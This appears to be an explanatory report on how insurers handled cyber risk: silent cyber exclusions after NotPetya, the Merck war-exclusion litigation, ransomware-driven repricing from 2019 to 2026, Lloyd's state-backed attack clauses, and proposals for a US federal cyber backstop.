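Marsh's *Silent Cyber* (2020) gives the example of malware that scrambles the data in an industrial controller and starts a fire that burns down a factory. If the owner has fire insurance, the property insurer would probably have to pay. But the insurer set the premium by looking at things like the sprinklers and building materials, and may never have asked who could reach the controller over the internet.

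Lost data is harder to classify. Property policies typically cover physical loss or damage to tangible property, but a wiped hard disk looks and weighs the same as before. American courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as physical loss or damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that computers were physically damaged when they lost their programming after a power cut. In 2003 a California appeal court held that a company's loss of its database was not a physical loss.

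Data breaches led to disputes over general liability policies, which cover claims by third parties. In 2011 hackers stole personal details from tens of millions of accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network, and customers sued. Sony claimed on its general liability insurance, which covered the publication of material that violated someone's privacy. A New York judge ruled in 2014 that this cover applied only if Sony itself had published the material. Sony appealed, but the parties settled in 2015 before the appeal court ruled.

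### What the older exclusions missed

Some insurers had been excluding cyberattacks for years. The best-known clause, CL380, is the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003). It excludes any loss arising from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". Insurers used it widely in policies for ships and energy installations.

The clause doesn't apply to accidents. If a faulty software update causes a ship to run aground, the insurer still pays, because nobody has used a computer to inflict harm. If a hacker causes the same grounding, the shipowner gets nothing, although the damage is identical and the owner may have been equally careless in both cases.

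The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, reviewed the market in 2015 and 2016. Its letter to chief executives, *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), reports that cyber exclusions were not widespread among property insurers and that aviation insurers used none. Aviation underwriters thought the risk was minimal or zero, which the PRA found concerning.

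Moulder also warned that policies that were silent on cyber attacks would cost insurers more over time. Attacks were growing more common, and the more publicity they got, the harder it would be for an insurer to argue that it had never meant to cover them.

Market statistics were little help in measuring the problem. Lloyd's told underwriters to record a policy under its main class of business if it covered cyberattacks only because it didn't exclude them, so a property policy with silent cyber cover was recorded like any other property policy.

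### NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, attackers sent out the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It spread between computers on a company's network by using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't restore the files. A multinational with an office in Ukraine could lose computers on other continents within hours.

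The United States and Britain blamed Russia for the attack, which was aimed at Ukraine. Actuarial Post's *Lloyds cyber war exclusion clauses stops future claim wins* describes its massive effect on companies elsewhere, including the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez. Both sued their insurers, which had refused to pay on the grounds that the attack was an act of war.

The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which estimates insured losses for the industry, put the insurers' share at more than $3 billion and attributed roughly nine-tenths of that to policies that weren't sold as cyber cover. If so, silent cyber cost insurers around $2.7 billion in a single attack. Romanosky and colleagues estimate that American insurers collected only about $2 billion a year in premiums from all their cyber policies. These loss figures are rough, but the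 size of the cyber insurance market was clearly a poor guide to how much cyber risk insurers had taken on.

### Regulators ask insurers to choose

Moulder's letter used the term "silent cyber" seven months before NotPetya, although Leung and colleagues date the idea to the period after the attack. The PRA published its expectations, SS4/17, on 5 July 2017, eight days after NotPetya. It had been consulting on them since the previous November, so the attack mostly confirmed a problem that the regulator was already addressing.

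The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure. They could charge for the risk and cover it openly, exclude it, or cap it. A board could offer the cover free only after a full assessment of the possible losses. Boards also had to see stress tests for events as rare as one in 200 years, such as the failure of a cloud provider that many customers used. The consultation draft, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2016), had covered only attacks, but the final version added accidents, which the CL380 exclusion did not address.

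In May 2018 the PRA surveyed insurers to see what they had done. Sweeney (2019), in *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported the results to chief executives on 30 January 2019. For property, marine, aviation and transport insurance, firms' estimates of their silent exposure ranged from zero to their full policy limits. Some of the variation came from differences between policies, but Sweeney thought much of it reflected how firms saw the risk. Some firms expected a cyber event to cost them as much as a major American natural catastrophe. Most firms were confident that their reinsurers would pay in a silent cyber catastrophe, though not all could show why.

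Sweeney asked for action plans by the middle of 2019. Lloyd's went further on 4 July, when Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, told Lloyd's underwriters that every policy must either cover cyber losses explicitly or exclude them. The rule applied to property damage policies that started on or after 1 January 2020, with liability insurance and reinsurance to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when it added up its exposure.

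The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published model clauses that November. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* explains that LMA5400 excludes cyber losses, whether malicious or accidental, but still covers a fire or explosion caused by a cyber accident. LMA5401 is similar but excludes those fires and explosions too. For ships, the association's *Marine Cyber Endorsement* (2019) keeps CL380's exclusion of cyber attacks and confirms cover for losses in which nobody used the computer to cause harm.

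A factory owner with ordinary fire insurance would probably fare as follows:

| Event | No cyber clause | CL380 | LMA5400 | LMA5401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault starts a fire | Paid | Paid | Paid | Not paid |
| Malware starts a fire | Paid | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |
| Malware wipes data but damages nothing else | Disputed | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |

Even where LMA5400 covers fire damage to a factory, it excludes the income the factory loses while closed, according to Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage*.

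### Clearer policies with less cover

Lloyd's did not require insurers to exclude cyber losses, and the model clauses were optional, but Marsh found in July 2020 that most insurers had chosen exclusions, sometimes with limited cover restored. Marsh blamed the short deadline and insurers' fear that one event could trigger many policies at once. The first deadline came less than six months after the instruction, which made exclusions fairly predictable because an insurer could add one quickly, whereas covering the risk explicitly meant estimating and pricing it.

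The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) treats cyber losses differently for different types of insurance. The clauses written for employers' liability only confirm cover. For most directors' and officers' policies, one clause confirms cover in full and another confirms it with a limited exclusion. The clauses for commercial property exclude cyber losses, and some then restore limited cover, though a property insurer can use a generic clause to confirm cover instead. Moulder had already accepted that directors' policies couldn't reasonably exclude cyber, since they exist to cover a broad range of claims against executives. Employers' liability probably kept its cover because the law often requires it, which is also why American workers' compensation kept its cover after September 2001.

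Some new exclusions also created uncertainty. Marsh complained that insurers used very different wording, and that some clauses removed cover for an ordinary fire if a computer played any part in the events leading to it. Marsh is paid to arrange cover for buyers, so it had reason to dislike exclusions, but a clause that broad could remove much of a modern factory's fire insurance. The PRA was still warning firms about silent cyber in January 2022, according to Insurance Post's *PRA flags climate change and silent cyber in Dear CEO letter* (2022).

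The change was probably worth it for insurers, because a firm that can't tell whether its exposure is zero or the full value of its policies can't decide how much capital or reinsurance it needs. Buyers gained less. Claims for lost data had been doubtful, and once they were clearly excluded, buyers at least knew they needed a cyber policy. But buyers also lost a strong claim for fires caused by malware, and a cyber policy often didn't replace it, because few cyber insurers covered much physical damage and some excluded fire altogether. In 2020 a manufacturer could therefore have both property and cyber insurance and still not be covered for a factory fire caused by a hacker. Marsh describes "gap filler" policies for such losses, but they tended to be expensive and might not restore all the cover that the exclusion had removed.

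## Ransomware and the repricing of cyber cover, 2019 to 2026

Standalone cyber policies began to lose money while insurers were still removing silent cyber cover from their property policies. Claims on such policies in America averaged 42% of premiums between 2015 and 2019, according to ProgramBusiness, and rose to 73% in 2020. The small-business price schedule described earlier left 35% of the premium for everything except claims, so an insurer using it would lose money once claims exceeded 65% of premiums.

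Most of the early claims had come from stolen data, and insurers' application forms asked mainly about the data a firm held. Ransomware gangs encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key, so they don't need to steal anything they can sell. A small factory that couldn't run without its computers was a good target, even if it stored no card numbers on them and had looked like a safe customer to insurers.

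Insurers could have foreseen only part of the rise in losses from their claims record. Figures from the broker Aon in *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* show that claims per standalone policy rose sharply in 2018 and 2019, then fell for three years. But the average claim more than doubled over those three years, growing by 66% in 2020, 25% in 2021 and 7% in 2022. An insurer that correctly predicted the number of claims in 2020 could still have set its price far too low.

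### Premiums and losses by year

The premiums below for years up to 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. They exclude premiums from foreign insurers that sell specialist cover without a state licence. The loss ratios include the cost of investigating claims and defending customers in court, but not insurers' own expenses, such as commissions.

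| Year | Premiums | Change | Premium per policy | Loss ratio, standalone policies | Loss ratio, all cyber policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | – | $680 | About 47% | – |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | +22% | $690 | 73% | – |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | +75% | $1,290 | 68% | 67% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | +50% | $1,860 | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | −0.2% | $1,660 | 44% | – |
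| 2024 | $7.08 billion | −2% | $1,620 | – | 49% |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | +6% | – | – | 53% |

The 2019 loss ratio for standalone policies is calculated from the rise S&P Global reported for 2020. Carrier Management (2023) gives the ratios for 2021 and 2022, and Insurance Journal gives the one for 2023. For all cyber policies combined, the earlier figures are Aon's, as reported in *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023), and the later ones are AM Best's, as reported by Reinsurance News.

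The average premium per policy rose 2.7-fold between 2020 and 2022. This is a crude measure of price because it also depends on who buys and how much cover they choose. But insurers were reducing cover in those years, so the price of a given amount of cover may have risen more.

Much of the growth in 2025 may be due to bookkeeping. AM Best attributes most of it to one insurer that moved business from an offshore company to an American one, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The rating agency Fitch instead put growth at nearly 11% and attributed it to an increase in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

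Insurers with long experience of cyber cover could still lose money on it. AIG had sold cyber policies since 1997, but its loss ratio on standalone cyber policies reached 131.8% in 2021, the worst of the ten largest insurers. The ratio fell to 47.8% in 2022.

### What insurers changed

Higher premiums can cover higher average losses, but a wave of ransomware can hit many customers at once, so insurers also cut what each policy would pay. According to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), they raised deductibles and added sublimits, which cap one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. Some required coinsurance, where the customer pays a fixed share of each ransomware loss. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) shows that the combined limits large companies bought from several insurers shrank in 2021 and 2022.

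Here is how such terms might affect a manufacturer with a $5 million policy. The numbers are made up.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware loss | $3 million | $3 million |
| Deductible | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Customer's share of the rest | None | 50% |
| Ransomware sublimit | None | $1 million |
| Insurer pays | $2.95 million | $1 million |

Under the new terms the insurer would owe $1.375 million after the deductible and coinsurance, but the sublimit caps its payment at $1 million, so the manufacturer bears the other $2 million. The deductible and coinsurance give the manufacturer a reason to improve its security, while the sublimit mainly protects the insurer against accumulation.

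Insurers also turned away applicants with weak security. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes an airport that Allianz refused to insure because it managed its backups poorly, monitored its suppliers too little, and let staff log in remotely without multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Good backups let a victim restore its files without paying for the decryption key, provided the attackers can't reach the backups too. Some policies now exclude losses that result from the customer's failure to maintain adequate security.

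The number of American cyber policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, after growing by 21% the year before. Some firms presumably couldn't get cover and others wouldn't pay for it.

Insurers retreated much less from cyber cover than they had from terrorism cover in 2001. They mostly kept selling it, and within two years they were profitable again. One reason is that ransomware produced thousands of claims, most of them for customers' own losses, which insurers settle quickly. Cyber insurers could see that their prices were wrong and soon find out whether the new ones were right, whereas terrorism insurers had one enormous loss and no way to test a new price.

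Howden Re compares this with insurance for company directors, where lawsuits can take years. In that market, claims and expenses averaged 170% of premiums over five years before prices began to rise.

### Why prices fell while attacks continued

By 2022 cyber insurance was very profitable. Claims and expenses together averaged 70% of premiums worldwide, according to Howden broker figures cited by NAIC, leaving insurers 30% of premiums as profit before investment income. These profits attracted competition, and insurers prepared to sell much more cover in 2023 and 2024. They expected large companies to raise their limits and businesses outside the United States to start buying. Neither happened on the scale they had hoped for, according to Howden Re, so they competed for customers who were already buying cover.

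Cyber insurance prices worldwide began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, according to the broker Marsh's index in S&P Global. By 2025 Howden's index was 22% below its mid-2022 peak. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that Marsh recorded a fall in cyber prices of 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States in the last quarter of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was the eighth in a row with price cuts in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Howden Re found in May 2026 that prices were still above their 2020 level.

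Ransomware attacks didn't slow down. Since late 2019, gangs have run websites where they publish stolen data to pressure victims. These sites listed 1,460 victims in 2020 and 8,158 in 2025. But gangs have most reason to list victims that haven't paid, so part of the increase may reflect more refusals to pay. According to Insurance Journal, the insurance provider Cowbell counted 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but its customers' average ransom payment fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell attributes the drop partly to better backups and response plans.

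Many reported claims also cost insurers little. American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024, almost 40% more than in 2023, but closed nearly three times as many claims without payment as with payment.

Falling prices could explain the whole rise in the loss ratio since 2022. If claims had stayed the same while prices fell by 22%, the ratio for all cyber policies would have risen from 45% to about 58%. The actual ratio in 2025 was 53%. The price index is global and the loss ratios are American, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that claims haven't grown much relative to the amount of cover sold.

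That may not last, because attackers have changed their methods again. Ransomware attacks that only encrypt files are becoming rare, and most ransomware attacks in 2025 involved stolen data and extortion, according to figures Lockton cites from another insurance provider. Backups don't help a company whose attackers threaten to publish its customers' records. The customers can also sue, and AM Best reports that claims by third parties are rising by 30%. Since lawsuits take longer to settle than ransomware bills, cyber insurers could repeat the mistake of the directors' market and keep cutting prices before they know what their policies will cost.

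Insurers are also adding cover. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* notes that some policies now pay more generously when an attack on a supplier interrupts the policyholder's business. This helps buyers, but many of them share the same suppliers, so it also increases insurers' accumulated exposure to a single attack.

Cyber insurance prices kept falling after a very expensive attack in 2025, in which hackers halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes effects across the British economy and numerous class actions against the carmaker. In 2026, Marsh's British customers paid 7% less on average for cyber cover, and those with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion paid 19% less. Much of the damage from such an attack falls outside the victim's own insurance anyway. A small parts supplier that lost its orders would have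 needed its own policy covering a customer's shutdown, and few small firms are likely to have one.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly didn't happen and are therefore pessimistic about AI insurance.

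They blame missing data first. Many firms never report attacks, and attackers change tactics, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can establish that a firm uses multi-factor authentication but not that some old accounts lack it. Competition discouraged insurers from paying for technical inspections, so most set premiums by revenue and industry. A firm that improved its security therefore got little reduction in its premium.

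Lawyers made it harder for insurers to learn from the attacks they did know about. A written account of what went wrong can help the people suing the hacked company, so insurers may avoid collecting one. Pain and Romanosky report that, for the same reason, the specialists who clean up after an attack may not write formal reports or even record the steps they took.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts the point about lawyers but thinks the rest is out of date. Trout argues that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required controls, including multi-factor authentication. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and Pain for an association of insurance companies, so both have an interest in a favourable answer.

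Surveys seem to support them. In one, 76% of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for cyber insurance. But the firm that ran it sells security products, and companies can spend more without becoming harder to hack. Pain and Romanosky also cite a study of the controls insurers commonly assess, which found that organisations that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack were significantly less likely to make breach-related claims. These organisations are probably careful in other ways too, so the tests may not fully explain the difference.

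A study by Dingchen Ning, which Pain and Romanosky summarise, gives better evidence on how insurers behave. Ning used a large broker's records of American firms from 2019 to 2022, along with outside companies' scores of the firms' security. The data for 2021 and 2022 also included surveys in which firms assessed themselves. Firms were more likely to seek insurance after an attack or a fall in their outside score. A firm's survey answers helped predict whether it got cover, but its outside score didn't, and the score had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers mainly limited their risk by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms.

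This supports Schwarcz and Wolff on pricing, even in the years when insurers were strictest, though Ning notes that many insurers may not have had access to the outside scores. Firms that described poor security were less likely to get a policy, which supports part of Trout's reply. Ning also found no sign that firms became easier to attack once they were insured, so moral hazard doesn't seem to have offset any benefit from the requirements.

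Insurers can probably influence a firm's security more by refusing cover than by offering discounts. A firm won't spend $100,000 on security to get a $10,000 discount, but it might if a bank or customer insists that it have insurance. The threat of refusal works best when insurers all refuse the same applicants, as they came close to doing in 2021. When too many insurers are selling cover, a rejected firm can more easily find a less demanding one. S&P Global thinks insurers have generally kept their security requirements so far.

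### AI and the surge in known vulnerabilities

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use, had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. That was over twice the total for all of 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to around 1,400.

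Howden Re expects AI to bring more attacks and shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use, but not to make each attack much more expensive. Customers will have to install fixes faster, and Howden Re finds that insured companies already install them sooner than uninsured ones. That is encouraging, although more careful companies may simply be more likely to buy insurance.

Some insurers use outside scans to look for unfixed flaws before selling a policy. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security firm Black Kite scanned 18,160 AI suppliers and flagged a critical flaw at one in three. Black Kite's research chief calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole", so an insurer that refused every flagged firm would turn away some safe ones.

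The surge hadn't raised prices by the middle of 2026. Howden (2026) reports record ransomware activity in the first half of the year and a fourth year of price cuts. The surge may first affect cover through policies that exclude losses from inadequate security. A company that once had a few dozen urgent fixes to install might now have a hundred, and if hackers get in through a flaw it hasn't yet fixed, its insurer could argue that the exclusion applies.

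## State-backed cyberattacks: war exclusions and proposed government backstops

The insurers that refused to pay Merck and Mondelez for their losses from NotPetya relied on war exclusions, which existed long before hacking. In an earlier dispute over a hijacked airliner, courts had decided how to apply such exclusions to a new kind of violence.

### Pan Am and the limits of "war"

On 6 September 1970 two men acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked a Pan Am Boeing 747 over London. They forced it to fly to Beirut, where their colleagues loaded explosives, and then to Cairo, where it blew up after the passengers had got off.

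Pan Am's "all risk" insurers covered the plane for $24.3 million but excluded war, insurrection, riots and similar events. Other insurers in London covered the excluded events up to $14.2 million, and the US government covered the next $9.8 million of war losses. All of them denied that they owed anything.

The all-risk insurers argued that their exclusions covered all violence from riot to war, and so must include a hijacking. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974) and made them pay for the plane. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies and, if the wording is ambiguous, that its own reading is the only reasonable one. The judges defined war as hostilities between governments, or groups that at least function as governments, and the PFLP, which hijacked the plane, was neither.

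The judges were especially strict because the insurers knew about hijacking and hadn't named it in their exclusions. Hijackers had seized more than 200 commercial aircraft in the previous decade, including eight of Pan Am's. In 1969 London underwriters had drafted an exclusion for hijacking. Four months before the attack, a committee of American aviation insurers had concluded that their war exclusions probably wouldn't apply to hijacking.

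Courts do enforce war exclusions when armies are involved. During the Vietnam War, a drifting military flare burned down a milk plant near Saigon, and a court let the insurer refuse the claim even though nobody had aimed at the plant.

### Merck's $1.4 billion claim

Merck's insurers had one advantage over Pan Am's because the attacker was probably a government. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely organised NotPetya. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at over $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

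Merck had $1.75 billion of property cover above a $150 million deductible. Its policies expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage, so the insurers couldn't argue, as others had, that wiped disks weren't damaged. The insurers instead relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. They accepted that NotPetya might not be "warlike", but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

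A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge found that the insurers knew governments and private hackers attacked computers but had not changed the wording of their war exclusion, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. The law firm DAC Beachcroft calls the judgment "sparsely reasoned" in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023).

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) gives fuller reasons for the same result. The court held that the exclusion requires military action, and found no case in which a court had applied a similar exclusion outside a clear war or concerted military action. The insurers' best argument probably relied on the phrase "in time of peace", which suggests that the exclusion isn't limited to wars. But the phrase still has a use under the court's reading,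 because an air force can bomb a factory in peacetime.

Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, because Merck would have won either way. The appeal judges also declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. The exclusion could still apply to hacking that supports a military operation.

Merck had already settled with many of its insurers. The eight that appealed were disputing about $699 million of cover, and they settled in January 2024 before New Jersey's Supreme Court could rule. Mondelez had sued Zurich over a claim of about $100 million that involved a similar exclusion. That case settled in 2022, also before a higher court had ruled on the exclusion.

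### Lloyd's new exclusions

The Lloyd's Market Association published four new war exclusions for standalone cyber policies on 25 November 2021, eleven days before the trial ruling in Merck's case, which concerned property policies. According to Lloyd's *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), the most common war exclusion in its market at the time dated from 1938, and underwriters were using more than 40 versions.

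The strictest of the four new clauses excludes every state-backed cyberattack. The most generous excludes attacks during a war, attacks that do major harm to a country, and certain exchanges of attacks between seven named powers.

On 16 August 2022 Lloyd's made such exclusions compulsory through bulletin Y5381. From 31 March 2023, new and renewed standalone cyber policies had to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's security or its ability to function. Each policy also had to state whether it covered computers outside the affected country and how the parties would decide who was behind an attack.

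### How one clause works

Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) identifies the revised version of the most generous clause as the one insurers used most. This is *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, which the association issued in January 2023. Its main terms are:

- **War** means armed conflict involving physical force, between states or within one, whether or not anyone has declared it.
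- **A cyber operation** is the use of a computer by a state, or under its direction or control, to disrupt computer systems or to copy, alter or destroy information.
- **An impacted state** is a country where a cyber operation has had a "major detrimental impact" on its security, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking or hospitals.
- **Attribution** means deciding whether a state was responsible. The insurer and the customer consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's official statement.

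The clause excludes losses from war, from cyber operations that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, and from cyber operations that make a state an impacted state. Only the last exclusion has an exception for computers outside the impacted state.

Suppose malware like NotPetya costs a company $10 million in Ukraine and $90 million elsewhere. Ignoring deductibles and limits, and assuming that no country other than Ukraine suffers major harm, the insurer would owe:

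| What the evidence shows | Payment |
|---|---|
| No proof that a state was responsible | $100 million |
| A state was responsible, but Ukraine suffered no major harm | $100 million |
| A state was responsible and Ukraine suffered major harm, but the attack wasn't part of a war | $90 million |
| The attack was part of a war | Nothing |

The last row could easily have applied to the real NotPetya. Russian-backed forces were fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2017, so an insurer could have argued that the attack was part of that conflict. If the argument had succeeded, a drug company in New Jersey would have lost its whole claim, even though the exception for computers outside the impacted state seems to protect it.

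Suppose that no government blames anyone for eight months. The original 2021 version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. It also said that "no loss shall be paid" while the parties waited for an official attribution. If the government took unreasonably long, the insurer had to prove state responsibility with other evidence. A company with idle factories could run out of money while it waited.

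The 2023 version drops this freeze. The insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies, and a government's silence doesn't excuse it from paying. The insurer can take time to investigate, though. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, suggests that insurers may pay for the immediate response to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

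### Are the exclusions too broad?

Policyholders' lawyers and brokers disliked the new clauses. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) accuses Lloyd's of trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. The accusation is correct if the Merck ruling is the baseline, because the new clauses let insurers refuse some claims where no military action took place.

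The law firm Bradley, in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), objects that the original clauses don't define "retaliatory" or "major detrimental impact". The 2023 version of the fourth clause drops the first term but doesn't define the second. If hackers shut a third of a country's hospitals for two days, the insurer could reasonably argue that this was a major detrimental impact, and the customer could reasonably argue that it wasn't. After *Pan Am*, an American court might well resolve that doubt in the customer's favour.

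In *Moving towards clarity*, the broker Marsh worries that insurers could inadvertently exclude attacks unrelated to war. Marsh worked with the reinsurer Munich Re on alternative wording, but Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) also uses the phrase "major detrimental impact".

Insurers reply that most state-backed attacks are still covered, because few do major harm to a country. An industry defender quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* calls the clauses a start and expects them to evolve. The clauses at least show buyers that the exclusion concerns hacking, which fixes a problem that insurance law professors raised in the Merck case. The professors told the court that insurers could have used existing clauses to exclude or limit cyber losses.

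Lloyd's main reason for the exclusions is accumulation, the risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), an updated bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, argues that states may design attacks to cause widespread failures. This justifies some limit on cover, but the attacker's identity is a poor guide to how many policies an attack will affect. Turk acknowledges that not every state-backed attack is systemic and that systemic losses can have other causes. A criminal gang or a faulty update could disable the same computers, and the exclusions would not reduce what insurers owe.

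The updated bulletin also restricts cover for cyberattacks that are part of a war but cause losses outside the warring countries. Some insurers had been covering these losses. From January 2025, Lloyd's insurers could do so only through a clear and distinct grant of cover, such as a separate product. This makes the cover harder to buy, but it lets Lloyd's see how much of the risk its insurers have taken on.

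### When the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act covers a cyberattack

In December 2016 the US Treasury confirmed that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act can apply to standalone cyber policies. But the Act excludes professional liability insurance, and some insurers sell cyber cover under that heading. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that these policies make up 11% of the US cyber market, which is probably too low. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) notes that technology companies often buy policies that combine cyber and professional liability cover. If the Act excludes those policies, it leaves out some of the firms whose failure could cause the most widespread losses.

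The attack must also meet the Act's usual tests: violence or danger, damage in the United States, and an aim of coercing the American public or government. Officials have never applied these tests to a cyberattack, so these are only likely answers:

| Attack | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A militant group shuts down a power grid to force a change in American foreign policy | Probably |
| Protesters wipe a retailer's files to influence Congress | Doubtful, because deleting data may not be violent or dangerous enough |
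| A criminal gang shuts down hospitals for a ransom | Probably not, because the gang wants money |
| Malware aimed at Ukraine spreads to American companies | Doubtful, because the attackers weren't trying to coerce Americans |
| A foreign government shuts down a power grid to influence American policy | Doubtful, and not if it is part of a war that Congress has declared |

The Academy thinks American losses from an attack like NotPetya should qualify, because cyberattacks cross borders. That argument addresses the location of the damage but not the bigger obstacle, which is the attackers' purpose.

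The Academy also reads the Act as requiring the Treasury to find that nongovernmental terrorists were responsible. That reading may be too strict, since the Act's explicit exception is for wars that Congress has declared. But the Academy is right that investigators may take a long time to identify the attackers, and it proposes a separate standard for cyberattacks that wouldn't require knowing who was responsible. A public demand would sometimes reveal an anonymous group's motive. Without one, the Treasury could hardly judge whether the attackers meant to coerce anyone, so Congress would probably have to relax that requirement too.

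Certification wouldn't help a company whose policy excluded the attack, because the government shares only losses that insurers must cover. A foreign government's attack on the power grid might make the United States an "impacted state", and the Lloyd's clause could then exclude a company's losses there. Insurers can probably keep such an exclusion under the Act because it doesn't single out terrorism.

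### Proposals for a separate cyber backstop

In June 2022 GAO recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks called for a federal insurance response. That September the Treasury asked the public what a programme might cover, who should pay for it, what security measures it should require, and how it could avoid moral hazard.

Nearly four years later, in June 2026, the Federal Insurance Office was still studying the gap in cover. The utility insurer AEGIS, the building owners' group BOMA and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wrote to the office in favour of a federal response separate from the terrorism programme. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewing the Act but called cyber unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished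 business*).

A separate programme could avoid the attribution problem by basing its trigger on the size of the loss. The government might pay part of insured losses above $20 billion from any single cyber event, whoever caused it. Insurers would still have to agree on what counted as one event, a question that the owners of the World Trade Center and their insurers disputed for years.

Setting a price for a backstop is harder because nobody can say how likely the government is to have to pay. Suppose it promised to pay up to $50 billion and had a 1% chance each year of paying all of it. A fair charge would be $500 million a year, or about 5% of the roughly $9.1 billion in premiums that the American cyber market collected in 2024. If the chance were 4%, the charge would be $2 billion, or 22% of premiums.

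Collecting the money afterwards, as the terrorism programme does, would be slow if only cyber customers paid. A 10% surcharge on their premiums would take about 55 years to raise $50 billion. A 3% surcharge on all the insurance in the terrorism programme would raise the same amount in about five years, but would also charge businesses that had never bought cyber cover. An advance fee seems fairer, even if the government has to guess the amount.

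The government could also require security measures before a policy qualified, as many insurers already do. This would reduce moral hazard among policyholders but wouldn't stop every attack. NotPetya came through a trusted supplier, although better internal controls might have slowed its spread.

If the government paid for the largest losses, insurers could become careless too. They would have less reason to limit how many of their customers relied on the same cloud provider. Large deductibles for insurers would help, as would a fee that rose with the amount an insurer could lose in a single attack.

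### Is private capacity sufficient?

Opponents think a backstop is premature. The NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, told the Treasury that cyber insurance was not in short supply the way terrorism cover was after September 11. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association acknowledged that systemic cyber events are hard to model and insure, but said private insurers were developing solutions.

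Reinsurance prices support them. The Academy reports that reinsurers are offering more cyber cover than insurers want to buy. Risk-adjusted prices for reinsurance that pays only above a set loss fell by 32% at the January 2026 renewals. Investors are also taking some of the risk. Beazley and Chubb issued cyber catastrophe bonds in December 2025, and Hannover Re issued one for cloud outages in March 2026.

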